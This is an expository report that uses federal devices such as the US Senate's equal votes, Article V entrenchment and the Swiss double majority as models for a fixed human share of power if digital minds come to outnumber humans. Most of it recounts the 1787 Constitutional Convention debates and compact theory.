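# Equal-unit representation in senates as a model for a fixed human share of political power

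## What equal-unit representation is and why a human minority might want it

Equal-unit representation gives every unit of a political union the same number of seats or votes, regardless of its population. The units may be states, cantons or whole countries. Such rules are most common in federations, unions whose members keep their own governments, and nearly always operate alongside another rule that counts people. The United States and Australia give each of their states the same number of senators, Switzerland counts cantons as well as voters when it changes its constitution, and the European Union combines equality among member countries with counts of population. The rule shifts power from large units to small ones, and constitution-makers have argued since the eighteenth century about what, if anything, justifies this.

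Humanity as a whole may face a similar question. Some philosophers think that computer systems, whether advanced AIs or emulations of human brains, could one day have interests that matter morally. Such systems, usually called digital minds, could come to vastly outnumber humans. If they also had votes, humans would be a permanent minority. Humans might then want a chamber or a veto that does not shrink with their share of the population, and might look to the small states of a federation as a precedent.

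### The federal devices

In a standard two-chamber legislature, such as the United States Congress, a bill becomes law only if both chambers approve it. Voters elect the House of Representatives from districts of roughly equal population within each state, and the Senate state by state. The Senate is the best-known case of equal-unit representation. California and Wyoming each elect two senators, although California has more than sixty times as many inhabitants.

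A double majority has a similar effect without a second chamber. An amendment to the Swiss federal constitution passes only if it wins both a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons.

A majority that dislikes a protection of this sort may try to repeal it. Entrenchment makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Article V of the United States Constitution contains an unusually strong version, under which no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. For a minority that expects to keep shrinking, entrenchment matters about as much as the seats do, because the seats have little value if the larger group can vote them away.

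### Why digital minds might outnumber humans

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, start from the fact that anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly. Firms can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to cover the cost. A population of digital minds could therefore grow exponentially, or faster, until energy, materials or some other limit stopped it, and changes that take centuries among humans could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime.

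The running example in this report is a single polity of 8 billion humans, roughly the world's present population, and 8 trillion digital minds. If the two populations started out equal, the digital one would reach that size in ten doublings, which would take a decade at one doubling a year. The most recent doubling of the human population, from 4 billion to 8 billion, took nearly half a century.

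Shulman and Bostrom adopt two principles of non-discrimination. If two beings have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, neither what they run on nor how they came into existence affects their moral status. They add that many digital minds will differ greatly from humans, so equal status need not mean identical treatment. But a faithful emulation of a human brain would meet both conditions, and it is hard to see why it would lack a citizen's claim to a vote.

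If political equality gives each digital mind a vote, ordinary democratic principles entitle an enormous digital supermajority to control the government, including welfare payments and the system of property. This is true even if the digital minds are not hostile and disagree with one another. In the running example, humans make up about a tenth of one per cent of the electorate. Voting as a single bloc, they could decide a question only when the digital minds had split more evenly than 50.05 to 49.95.

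Numbers of this kind can also be manipulated. A human child takes about eighteen years to become a voter and may by then disagree with its parents, whereas a copied mind is mature from the start and shares its original's opinions. Shulman and Bostrom foresee contests decided by who is willing and able to pay for the most "voting-clones". In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) raise the same problem in discussing digital rights. They note that beings with genuine moral standing seem to deserve political representation, yet "one AI instance, one vote" would give most power to whichever of them copied themselves fastest.

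### What experts expect

Nobody can say with confidence how soon this might happen, if it happens at all. The most direct evidence comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and it asked only about systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 73% chance that anyone will ever create such a system and a 50% chance that someone will do so by 2050.

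For the questions about growth, Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median respondent gave only a 40% chance that any digital mind would exist by then. On that assumption, the median estimates were one year for digital minds to match the collective welfare capacity of a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Respondents who expected rapid growth pointed out that the hardware used to train a system could then run many copies of it. Others expected shortages of energy or capital, weak demand or government limits to slow growth. Estimates varied widely, and the mean for matching a trillion humans was almost 500 years, even excluding respondents who answered "never".

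Total welfare capacity can differ from a head count because one mind with a very large capacity would weigh as much as many humans. But most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human capacity would contribute much in the first ten years, which suggests that they were thinking of large populations. Those populations would be hard to count. Several respondents asked whether parallel runs of one program, dormant copies or minds that merge their memories are one individual or many, and anyone compiling an electoral register would have to decide.

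The median respondent saw a 70% chance that, ten years after the first digital mind, at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently and proactively claim civil rights such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote. The median forecast was that only 30% of citizens would favour civil rights for them, compared with 50% who would favour basic protection from harm. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important, which limits how much weight the figures deserve. The figures still show that informed people take the possibility of a large digital population seriously. The running example uses 8 trillion minds, eight times the survey's highest threshold, to test institutions under strain.

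### Responses that leave a gap

A polity could give digital minds no votes. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have moved in that direction by enacting laws against legal personhood for AI, which broadly prevent AI systems from holding rights. How much exclusion wrongs a digital mind depends on what that mind is like. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI called Emma, who has the cognitive makeup of an ordinary adult human. Legal, political and economic rules govern her circumstances, but she cannot vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord, and her makers do not let her develop political views in case these anger some of their users. If her interests in taking part are like those of any other adult, excluding her wrongs her. A digital mind with no interest in politics,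 a possibility that some of Caviola and Saad's respondents raised, would have a weaker complaint.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulation might include reproduction quotas, a bond that creators post to cover the needs of the minds they make, or limits on the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the incentive for illegal copying. These measures help only while they are enforced. If the digital population grows large anyway, lawfully or not, humans will again face the problem of being outnumbered.

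Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share one vote with them. They argue that if humans could make exact copies of themselves at will, they would surely change the constitution to stop anyone from winning elections that way, and that a rule that is fair for self-copying humans is also fair for digital minds. Suppose that the 8 trillion digital minds consist of 8 million families of a million identical members, and that each family has one vote. The digital population would then cast 8 million votes against 8 billion human ones, and humans would need no special protection.

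Vote-sharing removes the reward for copying, as Shulman and Bostrom intend, but it suits some digital minds better than others. A company that designs new minds from scratch has no vote to share with them. A copy that has spent twenty years apart from the other copies, with its own work and attachments, would still hold a millionth of a vote, though the case for treating it as a duplicate would weaken every year. If most of the 8 trillion digital minds turn out to be distinct individuals with full claims to a vote, humans would again hold only a tenth of one per cent of the votes.

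Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise between humans and digital minds could serve both sides extremely well, since even 0.01% of the resources of so rich a world might satisfy most human wishes. They see a greater challenge in finding "institutional or other means" to maintain a policy that protects humans indefinitely, once digital minds outnumber and outpace them. They suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, and building AI systems to enforce permanent treaties. These suggestions do not settle what a legislature should look like in such a world.

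### Four forms of guarantee

A federal senate is an attractive model here because one can defend its unequal representation without believing that some people matter more than others. The people of Wyoming, for example, hold far more than their proportionate share of the US Senate. Shulman and Bostrom warn that anyone who defends a special privilege for humans must ask whether it resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy. If humans could claim a fixed share of power on the same grounds as Wyoming, they could accept that digital minds have equal moral status and still keep the share. This inference from a federation to another body is the federal analogy, and its soundness is very much in dispute.

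No published proposal seems to exist for a human chamber, or for a human veto over a legislature shared with digital minds. The four forms below are adapted from existing federal rules, and no party or author is known to advocate them.

The closest equivalent of a federal senate is a chamber that only humans elect and whose consent is necessary for all laws or for some. Digital minds would hold 999 of the 1,000 seats in a population-based chamber, but they still couldn't pass a law that a majority of the human chamber rejected. Members representing just over 4 billion humans, about one two-thousandth of the polity, could block what everyone else wanted. A narrower version would require human consent only on certain subjects, such as constitutional amendments or human property, but would lead to disputes over which bills those subjects cover. The consent requirement protects humans more than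 the chamber's existence does. *Tricameral Legislatures* (2021), a Slime Mold Time Mold blog post about deadlock in Congress, sketches a legislature in which any two of three chambers can pass a law. If one of them were a human chamber, the other two could pass laws without its consent.

Humans might instead hold half the seats in a shared chamber, say 500 of 1,000. Each human's vote would then weigh a thousand times as much as a digital mind's. Because a tied vote normally fails, the human members could block any bill by all voting against it. But if even one of them sided with a united digital bloc, the bill would pass, whereas a separate human chamber of 500 would block it unless 251 members voted in favor. A united human half of a shared chamber could also pass laws with the support of one digital member, while a separate human chamber would need the other house to agree.

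A double majority of humans and digital minds needs no reserved seats. A proposal would pass only if most humans and most digital minds voted for it. In a referendum, human voters would hold the veto directly, rather than through representatives whom others might persuade or bribe. When the Swiss rule is applied to only two units, a majority of units means both, so each group can veto the other's proposals. The separate count of all persons becomes redundant, since any proposal that wins a majority in both groups also wins a majority overall.

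The mildest guarantee is a weighted share, which gives humans more seats than their population would, but fewer than half. Bostrom and Shulman use ten per cent as an example of humanity's share of natural resources and wealth. The same share of a 1,000-seat chamber would be 100 seats, and each human vote would count for about 111 digital ones. Under simple majority rule, the 100 human members voting together could defeat any bill that fewer than 501 of the 900 digital members supported. They could block a bill that all 900 supported only if the constitution required more than 900 votes to pass it.

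The forms also differ in how secure they are against abolition. Humans could block the abolition of a human chamber, a half share of the seats or a double-majority rule, provided that their veto extends to constitutional amendments. They could not do so with ten per cent of the seats, so that share would depend on a separate entrenched rule, such as one that requires human consent to any reduction.

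### The main views

Whether humans could claim any of these guarantees depends on why a unit should count apart from the size of its population. The bargaining view is that small units demanded equal weight as a condition of joining a union, as the small American states did at the Philadelphia convention of 1787. Defenders of compact theory see the union as an agreement among its founding units, which keep what they bargained for as a matter of right. Defenders of national theory answer that one people made the union, and that only its individual members have political claims. Supporters of the Swiss double majority hold that a change to the constitution should have the consent of most voters and of most cantons. The governments of the European Union compromised on degressive proportionality for their parliament, which gives larger countries more seats than smaller ones but fewer per inhabitant.

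## The case that equal weight is the price of union: the American bargain of 1787

On the bargaining view, the fact that there would be no union without equal representation is enough to justify it. A large state may think the arrangement unfair and still have good reason to accept it, if the small states will join on no other terms and a union with an unfair senate is better than none. Someone who holds this view can concede nearly everything critics say about the Senate. James Madison, a delegate from Virginia, came close to doing so. He fought equal representation throughout the summer of 1787 and defended the result in print the following winter.

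Madison's notes are the fullest record of how the small states won equal votes in the Senate. The convention met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, which gave each of the thirteen states one vote in a single Congress and required every state to agree to any amendment. The convention also gave each state one vote, and a delegation that split evenly counted for neither side. Rhode Island sent nobody, and New Hampshire's delegates arrived only after the July votes on the Senate.

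### From the Virginia Plan to Bedford's threat

Madison's *Tuesday, May 29* gives the text of the Virginia Plan, which Edmund Randolph presented that day. It proposed a legislature of two branches. Votes in both would be proportional to each state's financial contributions or its free population, so the small states would lose their equal vote. The people would elect the first branch, whose members would then choose the second from candidates nominated by the state legislatures.

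George Read of Delaware objected at once, reminding the other delegates that his state's commission forbade its deputies to accept any change in the voting rule and that they might have to go home. Madison replied, by his own account in *Wednesday, May 30*, that equality had mattered less under the Confederation than it seemed to. Congress relied on the state governments to carry out its decisions, so a large state's cooperation counted for more than a small one's, even though their votes were equal. A national government would act on people directly, so Delaware's vote would have the same practical effect as Pennsylvania's. Madison saw no more reason for equality among states than among counties of different sizes.

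On 11 June Roger Sherman of Connecticut proposed what historians call the Connecticut Compromise, with seats allotted by free population in the first branch and one vote per state in the second. He said the smaller states would never agree to anything else. His motion for equality in the second branch lost by six states to five, according to Madison in *Monday, June 11*.

William Paterson then offered the New Jersey Plan, which would have kept the existing Congress, given it new powers to tax imports and regulate trade, and added a federal executive and judiciary. In a footnote in *Friday, June 15*, Madison separates the plan's supporters into two groups. Connecticut and New York disliked the idea of a national government. New Jersey and Delaware disliked proportional representation, and some of their delegates would have welcomed a strong government if they could keep an equal vote in one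 branch of it. John Dickinson of Delaware told Madison privately that they would "sooner submit to foreign power" than lose equality in both branches. Dickinson was in effect asking for an equal vote in only one branch, which was less than the New Jersey Plan suggested.

The convention rejected that plan on 19 June. Ten days later it also rejected equal votes in the first branch, and Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut moved to keep them in the second. As Madison reports in *Friday, June 29*, Ellsworth described the country as "partly national, partly federal". He argued that proportional seats in one branch would protect the large states, while equal votes in the other would protect the small ones. He warned that, of the eastern states, only Massachusetts would listen to a plan that denied the states an equal vote in both branches. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts doubted that the small states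 could risk leaving. He asked whether Delaware would not be at the mercy of Pennsylvania if the union broke up.

Gunning Bedford of Delaware replied, in the debate Madison recorded in *Saturday, June 30*, that if the large states dissolved the Confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally, of more honor and good faith". Rufus King of Massachusetts was appalled. Bedford later explained that he had meant only that foreign creditors would side with whichever states still honoured the old agreement. Before he gave that explanation, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania had made his own threat, or at least a prediction, which Madison records in *Thursday, July 5*. Morris said that if persuasion did not unite the country, the sword would, and the gallows would finish the sword's work.

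### Madison on slavery and size

Madison thought both sides had misidentified the groups that needed protection. On 30 June he accepted that wherever a distinct interest was in danger of attack, "there ought to be given a constitutional power of defence". But he denied that small states had a distinct interest. He argued that the main differences between states came from climate and, above all, from whether they had slaves, so the serious division was between North and South.

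Madison had privately worked out a plan to match. The draft then before the convention counted five enslaved people as three in both branches. Madison's alternative would have apportioned one branch by free inhabitants only and the other by all inhabitants, counting slaves in full, so that the North had the advantage in the first and the South in the second. If, to invent an example, a northern state had 400,000 free inhabitants and a southern one had 300,000 free and 200,000 enslaved, the northern state would outweigh the southern by four to three in the first branch, and the southern would outweigh the northern by five to four in the second. Madison told the delegates that he had held the idea back because he did not want to encourage a division that was likely enough to arise by itself, and because the two branches would have unequal powers, which would upset the balance.

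The enslaved people in this scheme would have had no vote, so counting them in full would have strengthened their enslavers. Similarly, counting digital minds without giving them the vote would strengthen whoever controlled them.

The votes on the Senate did not split between North and South. In July, North Carolina supported equality while Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia opposed it. But Madison's claim was about the conflicts the new government would face once it was running, and the Civil War supports it. His reasoning also supports a human chamber, though it never supported equal votes for Delaware. Humans would share bodily needs that digital minds lack, so they might well have a common interest of their own. If the main conflicts in a mixed society were between other groups, such as owners of computing hardware and everyone else, a human chamber would address a division that few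 people were fighting over.

### The committee's terms and the vote of 16 July

Ellsworth's motion came to a vote on 2 July and tied, five states to five. The details in Madison's *Monday, July 2* suggest that chance played a part. Luther Martin, the only Maryland delegate in his seat, cast the state's vote for equality. The two Georgia delegates present split their state's vote. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Constitutional Journal*, one of Georgia's other two delegates was attending Congress, and the other was in New York preparing to fight a duel.

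Sherman said the convention was at "a full stop", and the delegates gave the problem to a committee with one member from each state. James Wilson of Pennsylvania objected that such a committee would decide by the rule one side was contesting. The committee's membership also favoured a deal. Teaching American History's *Gerry Committee* notes that Virginia's seat went to George Mason rather than Madison.

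The committee reported two proposals on 5 July, each conditional on the other. The first branch would have one member for every 40,000 inhabitants. It alone could originate bills for taxing, spending and official salaries, and the second branch could not amend them. Each state would have an equal vote in the second branch. Bedford presented this as a fair exchange, since the small states had given way on the first branch and on money bills and expected something in return.

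Madison thought the money-bill clause worthless because if seven states in the Senate wanted a bill, they could easily find a member of the lower house to introduce it. Senators could also hand amendments privately to its members, or keep rejecting a bill until it came back in the form they wanted. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts, who chaired the committee, called the clause the cornerstone of the accommodation. Madison made the stronger argument about its effects, but a concession can help close a deal if enough people on the other side believe in it or need something to show their constituents.

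In committee Sherman had suggested, as a further safeguard, that no decision of the Senate should stand unless the states in favour also contained a majority of the country's inhabitants. This early double majority would still have let small states block a measure by outnumbering its supporters in the Senate, but not use the Senate's separate powers to carry one against the wishes of states with most of the people. Madison records that the committee neither discussed the motion much nor approved of it.

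The large states made a last counter-offer on 14 July. Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed a Senate of 36 members, ranging from one for Delaware to five for Virginia. Delaware would have had 2.8 per cent of that Senate, against 1.5 per cent of the proposed House. Madison called the plan a reasonable compromise, but it lost by six states to four, according to his *Saturday, July 14*. Jonathan Dayton of New Jersey said that the smaller states could never give up equality. Madison warned that day that the inequality would grow, because every new state would have to enter on the same terms.

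The whole compromise passed on 16 July by five states to four. Madison's *Monday, July 16* lists Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina in favour, and Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia against. Massachusetts was divided, with Gerry and Caleb Strong voting for the plan. If either had voted against it, the vote would have been another tie. The National Park Service's *The Great Compromise* describes Gerry's support as very reluctant. The five states that carried equal representation in the Senate were due to receive 21 of the 65 seats in the first House of Representatives, about a third of the representation by population.

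A number of delegates from the large states met the next morning to consider whether they could refuse equal representation in the Senate. Some wanted to draft their own constitution and recommend it to the country, others preferred to give way, and the meeting ended without a proposal. Several small-state delegates attended, and Madison supposed that what they heard convinced them they had nothing to fear.

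Nobody ever tested whether the small states would have refused to join a union without equal votes in the Senate. Madison had predicted on 5 July that Delaware and New Jersey would accept what he considered a just plan rather than face the world alone, but Strong believed that the union would soon dissolve without an accommodation. Delaware became the first state to ratify the finished Constitution, and its vote was unanimous. This shows how well the terms suited Delaware, but not how it would have responded to worse ones. The bargaining view depends on the stronger claim that there would have been no union without equal votes, and the evidence for that is largely what the small states said while they were bargaining.

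### The proviso in Article V

The small states had won their equal vote, but an amendment could still take it away. The draft of Article V required three quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. Sherman feared that three quarters might combine to abolish particular states or take away their equal vote in the Senate. The draft already shielded two clauses from amendment until 1808, including the one that kept Congress from banning the import of slaves. Sherman thought it reasonable to extend the same kind of protection to the states generally.

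Madison reports in *Saturday, September 15* that Sherman first proposed guaranteeing each state both its equal vote in the Senate and control of its "internal police", meaning its domestic affairs. Madison objected that every state would then want a special clause for its boundaries or its exports, and the motion lost by eight states to three. Sherman next moved to delete Article V altogether, and lost again. Morris then proposed a clause that protected only the equal vote in the Senate. Madison attributes this motion to the "circulating murmurs of the small States", and it passed without debate or opposition. Morris had been among the fiercest opponents of equality in July, but two days before the signing he evidently thought the clause a small concession that would quiet the small states.

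The clause protects each state's "equal Suffrage in the Senate" from any amendment made without that state's consent. An amendment to give Wyoming one senator would fail if Wyoming refused, even if the other forty-nine states ratified it. Because the clause guarantees equality rather than a number of senators, an amendment that gave California a third senator would need the consent of every state left with two. The clause does not prevent changes that treat all the states alike, such as giving each three senators. It also did not prevent the Seventeenth Amendment, which in 1913 transferred the choice of senators from state legislatures to voters. The clause has no expiry date, unlike the protection for the slave trade. Lawyers have proposed ways around it, such as repealing it before reducing any state's vote, but no one has yet tried them.

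Article V does not specify how a state gives its consent, but a similar clause for humans would have to specify how humanity gives its own. A state's legislature can consent on its behalf, but humanity has no such body, so the clause would have to name one or require a referendum.

### What *The Federalist* claimed

During the ratification debate, Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay defended the Constitution in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays written under the shared pen name Publius. *Federalist 62*, which historians usually attribute to Madison, appeared in February 1788 and deals with the Senate. It describes equal representation as "evidently the result of compromise" between large and small states and says that it needs little discussion. It then argues that if a single nation should give its districts proportional representation, and a league of sovereign states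 should give its members equal shares, a republic that is partly each may reasonably mix the two.

Publius puts little weight on this argument and says it is pointless to judge by theory a provision that everyone knows resulted from concession. He then makes a practical argument, quoted here from CSAC's *Federalist 62* (2024), a transcription from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution. Americans need a common government with adequate powers, he argues, and the smaller states are unlikely to agree to one that suits the larger states better. The larger states must therefore choose between the proposed government and something still more objectionable, and he thinks it prudent for them to "embrace the lesser evil". This is almost purely a bargaining argument about what Virginians and Pennsylvanians should accept, and it gives them no reason to think that Delaware deserves an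 equal vote.

In the rest of the essay (available in eCampusOntario's *The Federalist Papers*), Publius looks for advantages that might make up for the sacrifice. The equal vote recognises the states' remaining sovereignty and helps them keep it. It also means that no law can pass without the agreement of a majority of the people and then of a majority of the states. But Publius concedes that this protection would be more rational if the small states shared interests that differed from those of the other states and would be in particular danger without it. Madison had denied in June that the small states had any such interests.

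Madison also wrote Number 43, which gives two explanations for the proviso in a single sentence. The exception was "probably meant as a palladium to the residuary sovereignty of the States" (a palladium is a sacred object that keeps a city safe), and the states most attached to equality probably insisted on it. Madison had attended the convention and likely knew more than "probably" suggests, but the convention had met in secret and he was writing anonymously as Publius.

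The explanation from sovereignty is weaker than it looks. Wilson had answered it on 14 July, when he agreed that the states ought to survive but asked why their survival required equal votes. Large states were as attached to their own existence as small ones. A Senate chosen by the state legislatures could have defended state governments even if seats had been proportional to population. Equal votes also gave the small states extra power, and the essays offer little justification for this beyond the fact that those states had insisted on it.

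### Whether such a bargain binds

Agreements made under threat are usually open to challenge, but refusing to join a union is different from threatening a state that stays out of it. Delaware had no duty to unite with Pennsylvania and could set conditions for joining. Bedford's talk of a foreign ally and Morris's talk of the sword were closer to coercion. Since both sides used such language, neither can easily claim that it agreed under duress.

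Morris instead attacked the origin of the equal vote. In Madison's *Saturday, July 7*, he argues that the small states exploited the emergency of the Revolution when they "extorted from the large ones an equality of votes". With the emergency over, he said, the large states were free to consider what was right. Gerry supported his account of the history. He had voted for equal votes in the Articles of Confederation against his own judgment, under pressure from the public danger and the smaller states' obstinacy. The practice dated from 1774, when the Continental Congress gave each colony one vote because it could not measure their relative importance. A stopgap had become an entitlement within thirteen years, and the same could happen with any temporary rule for sharing power between humans and the first digital minds, since both sides would measure later concessions from it.

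Ellsworth replied that the states had pledged their faith to one another in the Articles and should keep it. Madison answered that Connecticut had itself broken that faith by refusing to pay what Congress requested. Federalist 43 takes this argument further in defending the rule that the Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, although the Articles required all thirteen to approve any change. Publius appeals to necessity and self-preservation, and adds that when one party breaches a treaty, the others may treat it as void. So the men who wrote the most durable guarantee in the Constitution had just set aside an equally explicit one. All thirteen states eventually ratified, which repaired some of the damage, but Rhode Island held out until 1790 and gave in only after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

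It is harder still to see why such a bargain should bind people who had no part in it. Nobody now alive agreed to the terms of 1787. The fact that a deal was made is not enough to bind them without some theory of compact, perhaps one that treats a state as a continuing body that keeps its promises and rights as its inhabitants change. The slave-trade clause was also a condition of union, and it appeared beside the equal vote in Sherman's argument, yet it harmed people who had no say in the agreement. If being necessary to the agreement were enough to justify a term, it would justify that clause too. The equal vote is a far lesser imposition, but it also burdens people who were absent, including everyone later born in a large state. Most digital minds would be in the same position, since they would come into existence after any founding agreement with humans.

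The lesser-evil argument also depends on how bad the alternative is. A Virginian in 1788 could weigh the Senate against disunion and foreign intrigue. A Californian today has no reason to fear that Wyoming will find a foreign ally, and the prudent case for keeping Wyoming's two senators is now mostly the disruption and danger of breaking an entrenched rule. Those are real concerns, but they apply to any entrenched rule, good or bad. With humans and digital minds the balance could change much faster, since a digital population that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years. Humans might secure a chamber at the outset, while digital minds still needed their consent or their power stations. Once that need had passed, the majority would have no reason to keep a bargain that rested only on mutual need.

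King was less troubled by the weakness of written guarantees. He said on 30 June that a solemn compact might restrain superior force, and that if it could not, nothing else could. His example was the union of 1707, in which Scotland accepted a small minority of the seats at Westminster in return for articles that protected certain Scottish rights. King said that England had not violated those articles in the eighty years since. He offered this as a reason to deny the small states an equal vote, since written rights had served the Scots well enough without one.

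Other delegates looked for a compromise. On 30 June Benjamin Franklin proposed equal votes on state sovereignty and appointments, and votes on money in proportion to what each state paid. Randolph came to the convention on 16 July ready to offer equality in a fixed list of cases, but dropped the idea when he found that the small states had already won it in all of them.

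## The case that founding members are owed equal weight

Compact theory gives small units a firmer claim than a bargain based on mutual need. It holds that the others still owe each founding unit what they promised, even after they no longer need that unit, just as a borrower still owes a debt after the need for the loan has passed. The strongest form of the argument, assembled from the writings of its American defenders, is as follows.

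1. Before the union existed, each unit governed itself, and no other unit had authority over it.
2. Each unit joined by its own decision. The others could not have made it a member by majority vote.
3. On joining, each unit gave up some of its powers on stated terms, which included a share in common decisions.
4. A party to an agreement does not lose its rights because the other parties outvote it.

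It follows that a unit's agreed share in common decisions stands until that unit consents to a change.

The argument supports keeping whatever terms the parties chose, equal or not. Three partners in a law firm might hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the votes and still need unanimous consent to rewrite the partnership agreement. The junior partner can block new terms just as the senior one can, but that does not entitle her to a third of the votes. So these premises support equal weight only for units that were already promised it. To show that founding members are owed equal weight from the start, a defender also needs the premise that bodies of equal standing should have equal votes in whatever they create together.

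### Equal standing in 1787

William Paterson argued at the Philadelphia convention that a confederacy "supposes sovereignty in the members composing it, and sovereignty supposes equality", according to Madison's *Saturday, June 9*. He compared states with citizens. A citizen who owns forty times as much property as another should pay more towards the common protection, he said, but nobody would give him forty times as many votes. James Wilson answered that a large state's extra votes would represent people, and he asked whether it should take 150 Pennsylvanians to balance 50 citizens of New Jersey. Paterson's comparison works only if states, rather than people, are the right unit to count.

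Wilson also attacked the argument that states are owed equality because they are sovereign. He said that every man is naturally sovereign over himself and equal to every other, but can't keep that equality under a civil government, and that a state can't keep it under a federal one. This doesn't show that states must give up an equal vote. People who enter civil society give up their independence, the freedom to disregard what the others decide, but they can still have an equal vote. Wilson himself wanted equal numbers of people to have equal representation. If states resemble individuals, as Wilson assumed, they should accept being outvoted and keep one vote each.

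Delegates from the small states disagreed about whether an equal vote was just. David Brearley of New Jersey, who seconded Paterson's motion, said he would not call it fair for Georgia to have an equal vote with Virginia. The only remedy he saw was to erase the existing boundaries and divide the country into thirteen equal parts. On 27 June, Luther Martin of Maryland spoke for more than three hours, reading aloud from Locke and from Vattel, a Swiss writer on the law of nations, to show that states, like individuals, begin equally free. According to Madison's *Wednesday, June 27*, Martin held that the equal vote was "founded in justice and freedom, not merely in policy".

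Martin later gave the best reply to Wilson's arithmetic. He argued in *Genuine Information III*, part of his 1788 report to the Maryland legislature, that a citizen's importance depends on his position in his own state. If a Pennsylvanian is as free at home as a New Jerseyman and has as great a share in making his state's laws, the two are already equal, and giving each state one vote takes nothing from either. This argument is persuasive for a union that deals only with its member governments, as Martin thought a general government should. It is much less persuasive for a union that taxes and imprisons individuals, because a Pennsylvanian's share in his state's government no longer determines how much say he has over the laws he lives under. Martin's reply therefore would not apply to a legislature that made ordinary law for individual humans and digital minds.

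Madison disputed the premise of prior self-government. In the debate of 29 June, printed in the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*, he said that political societies range by degrees from the smallest corporation to the most perfectly sovereign empire, and that the Articles of Confederation already limited the states' sovereignty. Compact theorists can grant this, since they need only the weaker point that no state had agreed to let a majority of the others change its constitutional position. Madison's *Saturday, June 16* records Paterson's earlier argument for that point. Paterson said that if no confederation existed, the states were equal sovereigns and none could be bound without agreeing, and that if one did exist, its articles could be changed only unanimously. He added that even if the large states had conceded the equal vote only under the pressure of war, a donor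 cannot take back a gift without the recipient's consent.

Paterson's dilemma showed that New Jersey had a strong right to stay out of the new union, but not what share of power it should have if it joined.

### Whose consent made the Constitution

The way the states ratified the Constitution is the best evidence for the premise that each consented separately. Voters in each state chose a convention, and the Constitution bound only the states whose conventions had approved it. North Carolina stayed out of the Union until November 1789. There was no national vote, and a majority of all Americans could not have brought in a state that refused.

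Although Martin was compact theory's most committed advocate in 1787, he thought ratification by conventions was evidence that the Constitution was not a compact among states. In *Genuine Information* he complained that the Constitution's introduction made it a compact among individuals, and that the people were to ratify it when the states should have done so "as States". He found only one federal feature, that state legislatures appointed senators and each state had an equal vote, and he reported the view that even this was federal only in appearance.

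Madison resolved the difficulty in 1800 by defining "state". Virginia's legislature had declared in 1798, in a resolution he drafted, that federal powers result from "the compact to which the states are parties". In his *Report on the Virginia Resolutions*, he distinguished four meanings of the word: a territory, its government, the society organised under that government, and the people who make up that society, acting in their highest sovereign capacity. The parties to the Constitution, he wrote, were states in this last sense. A ratifying convention was therefore the right body to give a state's consent. The definition also means that a governor or legislature has no claim of its own under the compact, only whatever authority the people of the state have given it.

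Justice Clarence Thomas revived this account nearly two centuries later, in *U.S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton*. Arkansas voters had amended their state constitution in 1992 to keep long-serving members of Congress off the ballot. The Supreme Court struck down the amendment five to four, and Stevens (1995) wrote for the majority that such a fundamental change required an amendment to the federal Constitution. Thomas replied in dissent that the Constitution draws its authority from "the consent of the people of each individual State", and noted that an earlier draft of the preamble had listed the thirteen states by name. Scholars have suggested that the drafters dropped the list because they could not be sure every state would ratify.

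The New Republic remarked that the four dissenters had come within one vote of resurrecting these first principles, and presumed that they had thought about where the principles might lead. Thomas drew only a limited conclusion from them. He argued that if the people of each state are the source of all power, then a power that the Constitution neither grants to the federal government nor denies to the states belongs at the state level. He did not claim that Arkansas could set aside a valid federal law, and he accepted that the people of each state had agreed to be bound even by amendments they refused to ratify. He also did not use the argument to defend equal votes in the Senate.

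### Equal weight, veto and exit

Thomas's restraint is unusual. Defenders of compact theory have often argued from a state's equal standing to a right to veto federal acts, and from there to a right to secede. An equal vote entails neither. If fifty states have equal votes, one of them can lose every vote 49 to 1 and still have the weight it was due. An equal vote gives a state a part in decisions that bind it even when it loses. A veto would exempt it from some of those decisions, and secession would end its part in all of them. Existing unions also combine these rights differently. American states have equal votes in the Senate but no recognised right to secede. Members of the European Union may leave, and each can block treaty changes, but they have very unequal numbers of seats in the European Parliament.

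The claim to a veto grew out of a dispute over civil liberties. In 1798 Congress passed the Alien and Sedition Acts, which let the President expel foreigners he thought dangerous and made some criticism of the government a crime. Kentucky's legislature responded with resolutions secretly drafted by Thomas Jefferson and reprinted in the American Battlefield Trust's *1798*. The legislature called each state a party to the compact and claimed that, because the parties had no common judge, each had "an equal right to judge for itself" whether the others had broken the compact. Virginia added in its own resolution that the states had a duty to "interpose" against dangerous abuses of power.

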